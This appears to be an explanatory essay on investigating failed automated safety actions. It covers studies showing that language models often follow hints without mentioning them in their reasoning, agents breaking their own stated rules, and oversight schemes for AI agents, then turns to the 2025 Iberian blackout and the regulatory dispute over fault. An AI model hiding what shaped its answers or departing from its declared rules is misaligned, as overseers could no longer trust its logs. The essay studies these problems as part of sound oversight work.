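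A log can also lose evidence of what influenced a model's answer if it keeps only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, while the opposite happened in only 0.5%.

Later in 2026, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described tests of 30 models, including several released that year. Anthropic had reported that its newer models rarely used such hints, which made this kind of test uninformative, but all 30 models still followed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint but rarely mentioned it. All 30 models were more faithful when the hint they followed was wrong than when it was right.

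Two of the Redwood findings make investigation particularly difficult. With many of the newest models, customers see only a summary of the chain of thought, so their logs can't contain the original. The researchers also could not reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek R1, although its weights are public. The model followed wrong hints much less often than in the original study, and they could not explain why.

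The absence of a suspected cause from a chain of thought is strong evidence against that cause only if the agent usually mentions such influences when they matter. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a misleading label on the camera image made an agent close a door, and that the agent would never mention the label unless it had mattered. If the agent mentions such influences 25% of the time, the omission lowers the probability only to 27%. If it mentions them 90% of the time, the omission lowers it to about 5%. The investigator would need to know the rate for that model and that kind of influence, and Young's results show how much the rate can vary with both.

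The experimenters knew that a hint had mattered because they ran the question with and without it. Similarly, an investigator who can replay the agent's decision can remove the label and see whether the door still closes. This is a better way to find out whether the label mattered than relying on what the agent wrote.

An agent's decision may also contradict its own reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker. They almost always made the move they had announced, with contradictions in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (A program that guessed the announced move from the free text reported at least 22% for two of the models, mostly because it misread them, so a log should record the decision in a separate field.)

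But the model's announced move did not always follow the rule it had just written down. In one case, Haiku estimated that it had a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7% to break even. Its stated rule was to raise the bet if the difference was more than five percentage points, but it only matched the bet, because the hand looked marginal. In one run, 13.9% of decisions broke the model's own rule, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8%. An agent in charge of the pump-room door could similarly write down the correct set point and then fail to apply it.

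### What official guidance asks for

In their December 2025 principles for AI in industrial control, CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The agencies leave it to the operating organisation to decide which humans are responsible for what. The organisation should define everyone's role in advance, including the roles of the AI's maker and the company that integrates it into the plant.

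They recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, the actions of an agent working through an engineer's account will look like the engineer's. Where AI changes control logic directly, they recommend safety thresholds or a second sensor to bring in a person, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operating organisations should also decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the failsafe takes over.

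After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it is working and afterwards. The agent's developer should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The organisation that deploys the agent should protect those logs against tampering. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their logs consistent, because otherwise it could be impossible to combine the logs from different companies, even if each company keeps a good log of its own agent.

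Both sets of guidance are voluntary, unlike the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. The advice to log reasoning is sensible, as long as investigators treat the logged reasoning as a claim to check.

### SecODD and the wrongly isolated server

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose a more detailed scheme for AI agents that defend computer networks. When such an agent detects an attack, it may disconnect a server or freeze an account. The scheme borrows from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under declared conditions.

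The operating organisation declares which combinations of equipment, time, data and response it permits for the agent. For example, it might let the agent isolate a test computer during normal operation but forbid it to act on customer services during maintenance. The declaration can allow exceptions, such as isolating a production server when there are strong signs of ransomware. The agent is always in one of four states: it only advises, it takes actions that staff can quickly undo, it takes high-impact actions that people authorised beforehand, or it is halted.

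The scheme also measures human oversight:

P_int = the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the time limit, given its state and the time

The organisation estimates the probability that supervisors meet the limit from drills, response logs and records of who was on call. Suppose they meet it in 30 of 40 drills, with 19 successes in 20 drills by day and 11 in 20 by night. The estimated probability is 75% overall, but 95% by day and only 55% by night. The organisation might then decide that, at night, the agent should advise but not act.

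To show that it took due care, the organisation would have to meet seven conditions:

1. It has declared the permitted scope and listed the forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a time limit.
3. Independent testers have evaluated the agent, including in simulated attacks and in a trial where its decisions had no effect.
4. Tamper-evident logs record inputs, software versions, commands and overrides.
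5. Staff install safety updates by the maker's deadline.
6. Staff have several ways to override the agent, and regularly rehearse overriding it and undoing its actions.
7. The organisation reports incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Meeting all seven would be evidence of care but would not give legal immunity. After an incident, investigators would calculate how strongly the organisation has to answer for the action:

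L = α × (1 if the action was outside the scope) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if a due-care condition failed)

Regulators or other policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. L is not a sum of damages.

In the main example, a critical server renames huge numbers of files during an approved migration. This resembles ransomware, so an agent isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account. The isolation interrupts a service customers were using. The logs are complete, supervisors could have overridden the agent in time, and staff had rehearsed undoing the isolation. But the declared scope did not account for the migration, so Kang and colleagues count the action as outside it. With all the weights set to 1 and P_int at 0.9, L is 1.1. If the action had been within the scope, L would have been 0.1.

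Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the operating organisation, which did not tell the agent about the migration. The supplier is also responsible for how the agent handles changed data. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to advising when it lacks current information about planned changes, and would require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. Designers of fire systems use the same remedy when they make a system wait for a second detector.

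An organisation could dispute the finding, because a declaration that doesn't mention a migration doesn't obviously forbid acting during one. The scheme works only if the declaration also states what the agent may do when information is missing. The formula is also harsh on very fast actions. If an attack must be stopped within a second, P_int is close to zero, so the organisation gets almost the full β even if the action was necessary and properly authorised.

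Kang and colleagues evaluated their rules analytically by applying them to two invented scenarios, so the passes and failures follow from their assumptions. They did not test the scheme in a working security centre, and they acknowledge that the thresholds and weights still need calibration against real data.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Suppose one agent plans a factory's work, others direct its robots, and another is supposed to stop the robots if a person comes too close. If a robot injures someone, the makers of these agents may blame one another. Du and Chen designed Audita for such cases. Every message between agents carries its sender's digital signature and cites the earlier messages that prompted it, and a hash tree makes later changes detectable.

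The operating organisation defines the harm, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita first discards any command whose effects never reached the harmful event. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, counting a required message that nobody sent as well. Each set gets a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the set, and |W| is the number of other events that the calculation must hold fixed; |W| is often zero. An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any set that includes one of its messages.

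In one pump-room case, the early door, the badly placed alarm and the paint together killed the technician. Correcting any one of them would have been enough to prevent the death, so each has a grade of 1. In another, forty people each left an item that delayed the technician by 0.3 seconds, and the technician was two seconds short. Making up that time would have required removing seven items, so each person's grade is 1/7. The grades need not add up to one, because they measure how close each contribution came to deciding the outcome, not shares of the compensation.

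Audita then replays the incident with each suspected cause removed, and reports it as a cause only if the risk of harm falls. It finds an agent at fault only if the agent was a cause and also broke a duty declared beforehand. The duty requirement protects innocent agents from being framed. A malicious agent can set up harm that occurs only when an innocent agent sends a routine message, which makes the innocent agent a cause. Du and Chen simulated 600 such attacks, and Audita never found the innocent agent at fault.

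The method assumes that investigators can replay the agents exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita failed to attribute some of the responsibility but attributed none of it wrongly.

Audita was tested on language models that solved school mathematics problems as a team, and on simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident reports. In the mathematics tests, its average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In the simulated accidents, Audita's error was zero. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer.

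Du and Chen calculated the correct answers using the same definition of responsibility that Audita applies, so its perfect score shows that the program computes the definition correctly, not that a court would agree with it. When Du and Chen changed only the declared duties, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. On 184 existing logs that nobody could replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, slightly worse than the language models. Audita's advantage seems to depend on replay, and nobody has yet demonstrated that advantage on physical robots.

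### Fixed logic around a learned controller

A simpler option is to let the learned controller advise and leave the action to fixed logic. In the pump room, the learned controller could monitor the camera feed and warn the crew, but only the original rule, based on the water sensors, could close the door. Steam on the camera would then cause only a false warning. If the door closed, investigators could check the sensor readings against the written rule without replaying the model. This arrangement also removes much of the basis for a responsibility gap, because people wrote the rule.

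A learned controller can have more freedom if fixed limits constrain it. Hnatushenko and colleagues propose that the operator of a drilling rig set pressure limits that the learned controller cannot cross. They also propose presuming the maker or integrator liable for harm when the controller acts within its certified conditions, and the operator liable when it acts outside them. NSPE similarly considers AI acceptable where it adjusts a process within limits that conventional interlocks enforce.

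Limiting the controller to advice can delay the response. A camera might detect a burst pipe 20 seconds before the water reaches the sensors, but the controller can't use those seconds to close the door. Designers can recover some of the benefit of early detection by letting the controller start actions that do little harm if they are wrong, such as sounding the alarm. If the person on duty always follows the advice, the controller is in practice making the decisions.

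A fixed limit can also provide less protection when a learned controller repeatedly runs the process close to it. For example, the pressure vessel should rupture no more than once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs the process closer to the limit to save money, and the pressure becomes dangerous once a year instead of once a decade, the vessel may rupture about once a century, even though the interlock is as reliable as before. The trip records that IEC 61511 already requires should show the more frequent trips, which are a sign that the controller needs correcting.

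Some tasks have no simple safe limit, because almost any action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. For example, a defence agent cannot determine from any single measurement whether renamed files mean ransomware or a migration. But fixed logic can check the schedule of approved changes and block the agent from isolating a server during a migration.

It can also control when a machine may start again. In 2023, autonomous trucks at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia lost contact with their central system, and an excavator operator got out of his cab. As he was returning, the connection came back, and one truck started moving by itself and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. A rule that a truck must stay stopped until a person on site releases it would probably have prevented the collision, and people could have written that rule without understanding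 how the truck made its decisions.

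## Finding causes and assigning blame: the Iberian blackout of 2025

People investigate a failed safety action for two reasons. A causal inquiry is meant to find out why the failure happened, to help prevent another. A fault inquiry is meant to decide whether someone broke a duty and should pay compensation or face a penalty.

An inquiry into causes and an inquiry into blame can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a relay trips falsely because of an electrical effect that nobody knew about, and the plant's owner had also skipped an inspection that would have found nothing. The relay's design helped cause the trip, but nobody was at fault for it. The owner was at fault for skipping the inspection, even though this did not contribute to the trip. A causal inquiry would recommend a new relay, while a regulator might fine the owner for the missed inspection and take no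 action on the relay.

A witness who admits a mistake to an investigator looking for the cause of an accident may help prevent the next one, but the same admission could help a prosecutor convict the witness.

### The aviation model

In aviation, a treaty separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which governs international civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must keep the investigation separate from any court case. After the Überlingen collision, for example, German investigators looked for the causes, and a Swiss court decided who was guilty.

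Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation. A state may release them only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. Countries differ on whether the finished report can be used in court. American law bars the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, but in 2014 the English Court of Appeal let a dead passenger's family rely on a British investigation report in suing the pilot.

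Within companies, the equivalent idea is called "just culture". A 2014 EU regulation defines this as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This makes it hard for a controller to decide whether to report a mistake, because someone else will later judge whether it was grossly negligent.

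### Evidence from Denmark

The main argument for protecting people who report mistakes is that they will otherwise keep quiet. Denmark tested this in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), air traffic controllers had been failing to report cases of aircraft coming too close together, because they feared sanctions. Parliament then gave immunity from prosecution and discipline to anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report an incident and breaching a reporter's confidentiality are both offences. An employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty, but not as a punishment.

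Pilots filed over 75% more reports than before, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper presented by Denmark. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, and about 24% of them (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at the Danish air traffic company, said controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the first year after it.

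These figures don't isolate the effect of immunity, because the same law made reporting compulsory and created a new category for air traffic reports. But compulsion alone would probably have achieved much less, since an authority rarely learns of a near miss if everyone involved keeps quiet. The figures also measure reporting rather than safety. The reports revealed many situations where an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and companies then acted on them, which is the best sign that the reports were useful.

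### What victims are owed

Protecting witnesses can leave victims without a finding of fault. A family whose child died at Überlingen may want to know who wronged them, and they won't learn that from a list of safety recommendations. Human rights law gives some support to that wish. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people, partly because the Turkish criminal courts had not properly considered whether officials were responsible for the deaths.

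The Danish law avoids much of this conflict by excluding accidents. It waives punishment mainly where nobody was hurt, and in return the authority learns about dangers it would otherwise have missed. The case for immunity is weaker when people have died, because investigators usually know already that something happened.

The argument from fear also applies much less to automatic records than to people. A controller can stay silent, while a working recorder stores the same data however a court might use them. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in 1996, when it held that the right not to incriminate oneself doesn't extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. The risk with a recorder is that its owner never installs it, lets it break, or lets it overwrite the data.

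### The collapse of the grid

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the electricity networks of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. EU rules require an expert panel to investigate the causes of a blackout this severe. The panel's 472-page final report came out in March 2026. The fullest summaries are Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's own briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

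The Iberian blackout began with a rising voltage, unlike the British power cut of 2019, which began with a loss of generation and a falling frequency. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply it, large coils called shunt reactors absorb it, and generators can do either.

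Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output therefore absorbed only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was too high.

Two bouts of oscillation disturbed the network shortly after noon. Grid operators in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines, but these measures reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the oscillations were making the voltage dip. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the normal range for a 400 kV network.

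| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise in many places. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, removing another 928 megawatts |
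| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding is under way |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the Granada trip and two seconds after the first trip near Badajoz. The blackout was complete by 12:33:29, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

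Connecting more shunt reactors could have held the voltage down. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff had to switch the rest on by hand. Even someone who noticed the rise immediately had only 78 seconds to diagnose it, choose the reactors and connect them. Manual switching is adequate for slow voltage changes over a day, but it gave the control-room engineers little chance of stopping this rise. The panel recommended automatic control.

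The load-shedding relays acted as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, on the assumption that the network is short of generation. By then the network was short, but because high voltage had caused plants to disconnect. Disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The panel warned that such schemes can also cut off rooftop solar on the same circuits, removing generation the network needs.

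European incident rules also didn't count the high voltage that set off the collapse as a violation. The official scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, according to a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects some early commentators' claims that renewable energy or a lack of inertia caused the blackout. Inertia is the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy rotating generators provide. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. The way renewable plants controlled reactive power did matter, but Spanish regulations had prescribed it.

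### How self-protection spread the failure

High voltage can destroy a plant's electronics, so its owner has good reason to fit a relay that disconnects the plant. But a plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rises at neighbouring plants, whose relays may disconnect them too.

Suppose the rules require three plants to stay connected up to 435 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. Plant A's owner has wrongly set its relay to disconnect at 433 kV. Plants B and C have permitted settings of 436 and 439 kV. If the voltage reaches 433 kV, A disconnects and raises it to 436 kV, so B disconnects. That raises it to 439 kV, so C disconnects too. The wrong setting at A caused all three disconnections, because all three plants would have stayed connected at 433 kV if A's relay had been set to 436 kV.

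However, if the grid operator had let the voltage reach 436 kV, all three plants could have disconnected without breaking any rule. Correct settings protect the network only if plants must stay connected at voltages above the highest the operator allows. Spain's rules let the 400 kV network reach 435 kV at times, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin was therefore zero or 5 kV. With the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

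Owners also have an incentive to disconnect too soon. If high voltage could do €10 million of damage to a plant (L), and a needless disconnection costs its owner €10,000 in lost sales (C), the threshold formula, p* = C / (C + L), implies that the owner does best to disconnect when the probability of damage exceeds 0.1%. If the disconnection also imposes an expected cost of €1 million on everyone else, the right threshold is about 9%. The owner doesn't pay that million, so somebody else has to set the limit and check that the owner respects it.

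The panel found many plants whose protection settings differed from the requirements. Some would disconnect at too low a voltage, and others disconnected with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Some relays measured the voltage at a point away from the plant's connection to the grid, according to an Enlit article on the panel's findings. Such a relay can respond correctly to the voltage it measures and still disconnect the plant while the voltage at the connection is within the permitted range. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements.

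Rooftop solar systems added to the problem. Data from two inverter makers showed that many of these systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose. Neither the transmission operator nor most local network companies could monitor or control them, and the householders who owned them probably did not know that inverters have voltage settings.

### What the panel could not establish

The panel could describe how the collapse spread, but could not explain every plant's disconnection. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some data were missing, particularly for plants that tripped before the blackout, whose owners all said that they had no fault records to provide. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation had reduced output or disconnected for reasons that remain unknown.

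The exact order of events was also uncertain, because many trips happened almost together and some clocks were not accurate enough to put them in sequence. North American rules require most grid recorders to be accurate to a few milliseconds for this reason. The panel had to estimate the size of some disconnections and warned that its list might omit others.

The trips near Badajoz show why such details matter. In the first, a line carrying solar power to a substation opened at 12:33:16.460. Grid instruments recorded a voltage of 435.4 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, an article on the panel's interim report of October 2025. But the instruments calculate each reading from a short stretch of the electrical wave, so this reading may already have included the voltage rise caused by losing the solar plants. The interim report gave no reason for the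 trip.

If the voltage was already 435.4 kV before the disconnection, a plant required to stay connected up to 435 kV was allowed to disconnect, but one with a limit of 440 kV was not. If the voltage was 434.8 kV and the disconnection raised it to 435.4 kV, neither plant should have disconnected. A good recording made at the plant might have shown whether the voltage exceeded the plant's limit before the plant disconnected.

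Records were much easier to obtain in Portugal and France, where the grid operators collected them and passed them on promptly. In Spain, the panel wrote to the government and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, to ask for data. It later recommended a permanent arrangement for sharing data, so that future investigators don't have to negotiate legal terms first. It also wants companies to practise delivering standardised records within 24 hours of a major event.

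The panel's membership may have made companies less willing to share their records. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. They included one person from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish energy regulator, the CNMC, but nobody from a generating company. The panel's two leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. Even so, a company with a wrong setting would have been sending its records to a panel that included staff of the regulator that could fine it. There is no public evidence that any company withheld records for this reason, but aviation investigators try hard to avoid creating that temptation.

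### The dispute over fault

The panel left the question of liability to the national authorities. The chairman of ENTSO-E's board called the report "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability". The Spanish government had been similarly cautious in June 2025. When a reporter asked the energy minister whether the head of the grid operator should resign, she replied that the government's own report was not "any kind of trial", according to Daily Sabah's *‘Overvoltage’ triggered major April blackout, Spain says*.

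The companies had already begun to blame one another. Red Eléctrica (2025) called for generators to meet their voltage-control duties and for a review of relay settings, to prevent further incorrect disconnections. It maintained that load shedding had worked correctly on its own network, but it lacked the information to assess how well it had worked on the local networks.

Industry associations replied in October 2025 that the lack of voltage control was a key issue, and that the law at the time kept renewable plants from helping to control voltage (Strategic Energy, 2025). The American research institute EPRI also found that Spanish rules kept renewable plants in the fixed-proportion mode. It noted that unusually few large conventional generators able to control voltage were running that day. This finding counts against Red Eléctrica, which decides how many of these generators the network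 needs for voltage control.

The evidence supports part of each account. The panel found that several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, the minimum under the rules. It also found that shunt reactors were not in use and that the operating range left almost no margin. According to Enlit, the Spanish government's committee had listed both insufficient voltage control and "apparently improper" disconnections among its three main causes.

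Neither side in the dispute wrote all the rules. Spain's 435 kV limit dates from a 1998 operating procedure, and generators that fell short on reactive power faced no financial penalty. The panel urged national regulators to monitor whether their grid rules work and to enforce them. The CNMC therefore has its own interest in the outcome, because a finding that companies broke the rules reflects less badly on a regulator than a finding that the rules were inadequate.

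### The Spanish proceedings

In April 2026, just before the first anniversary of the blackout, the CNMC opened the inquiry into who was at fault. Ara's *The CNMC opens sanctioning proceedings following the power outage* reports that the CNMC had found "various indications of non-compliance", some of them long-lasting. The first cases were against the power companies Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol, and against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The CNMC suspected Red Eléctrica of failing in its duties in a way that harmed the system, which could be a very serious infringement.

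A week later the regulator opened 15 more cases about other days or periods. Eleven concerned separate Endesa facilities, and the other four were against TotalEnergies, Engie Cartagena, ContourGlobal La Rioja and the Ascó-Vandellòs nuclear company, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. Officials had come across these suspected breaches while investigating the blackout.

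The cases differ in what they could show about the blackout:

| Suspected breach | Cases | Connection with the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the CNMC linked to the blackout | First cases against Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol | Possible, but the CNMC has not named any of them as its cause |
| Grid operator's duties | Red Eléctrica | Possible, but the CNMC has not named this as its cause |
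| Other days or periods | The 15 later cases | Cannot have caused the collapse by itself, but may show a habit |

The CNMC has repeated that opening a case against a company doesn't attribute the blackout to it. To attribute the blackout to a company, the CNMC would have to show what would have happened if that company had obeyed the rules. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that doesn't mean any one plant's share would have been enough. The problem of many hands applies here too, and some of the evidence is missing.

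The regulator can impose a fine without solving that problem, because breaking the rule is itself an infringement. Compensation is harder to get, because customers normally have to show that the breach caused their loss. A Spanish consumer organisation began helping customers to claim in May 2026, and the gaps in the records may make those claims more difficult.

Spanish law caps fines at €600,000 for a minor infringement, €6 million for a serious one and €60 million for a very serious one. In June 2026, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the fines still at stake at €558 million. That is exactly the legal maximum for three very serious and 63 serious infringements, so it looks more like an upper limit than a forecast.

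The first proposed penalties are far smaller. On 3 December 2026, Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported that they were for minor infringements, with fines capped at €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the amounts, was preparing to send them to the companies, and might reduce some cases from serious to minor. The three very serious cases include those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

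The companies can contest these proposals. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). If all fifty ended in the maximum fine for a minor infringement, the fines would total €30 million. The CNMC has set the cost of restoring supply at €38.7 million, which consumers will pay through their bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026).

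The CNMC has also examined how the companies restored the supply. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC considered the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process beforehand and that some power stations in the emergency plans were unavailable. These failings can't have caused the blackout, but they may have prolonged it for some customers.

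### Whom missing records protect

When a plant has no record of its disconnection, the owner benefits if the relay was set wrongly, because the CNMC has to prove an infringement without the best evidence of what the relay measured. The grid operator may benefit instead if the voltage at the plant had passed the limit, because an accurate record would have shown that the plant was right to disconnect. The missing record harms customers with a claim and any owner whose plant behaved correctly but who cannot prove it.

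An owner who says there is no record may well be telling the truth. Small plants may never have had a recorder, others may have overwritten the data before anyone asked for it, and a recorder that nobody tests can fail years before it is needed. A 2016 EU regulation requires larger new plants to have fault recorders, but it leaves the plant owner and grid operator to agree on the triggers and sampling rates, and it generally doesn't cover older plants.

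A separate penalty for failing to keep a required record would reduce what the owner gains by not having one. Suppose an accurate record would have a 30% chance of proving a serious infringement, with a fine of €6 million. An owner without the record avoids an expected fine of €1.8 million. If the penalty for the missing record is €50,000, the owner is still €1.75 million better off without it. The penalty would have to be about €1.8 million to remove that gain, or €180,000 if the infringement were minor and the maximum fine were €600,000.

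The alternative is to presume that a plant without a record disconnected improperly. The EU's new product liability rules use a similar presumption against manufacturers who fail to disclose evidence. That presumption is reasonable in a claim for compensation but much harder to justify for a fine, because the regulator could punish an owner for a wrong setting that never existed. A separate offence of failing to keep the record avoids this problem, since the regulator has to prove only that the owner had a duty to keep it and didn't.

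Some objections to a large penalty are fair. Recorders break, and an owner who promptly reports and repairs a fault shouldn't pay as much as one who never bought a recorder. Householders can't reasonably keep fault records for their solar panels, so for small systems the duty should fall on the inverter makers, two of which gave the panel useful data. A large penalty might also tempt an owner to invent a record, although sending a hash of the record to someone else at the time of the trip would make that difficult.

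The penalty need not discourage anyone from reporting mistakes, because it would fall on the company, not on the engineer who admits to a wrong setting. It would also work best before a disaster. The panel recommended that grid operators check every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. If they asked for the fault record each time, they would find the broken recorders and some of the wrong settings while a single plant's disconnection was still harmless. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, so Spain or the EU would have to make this one mandatory.
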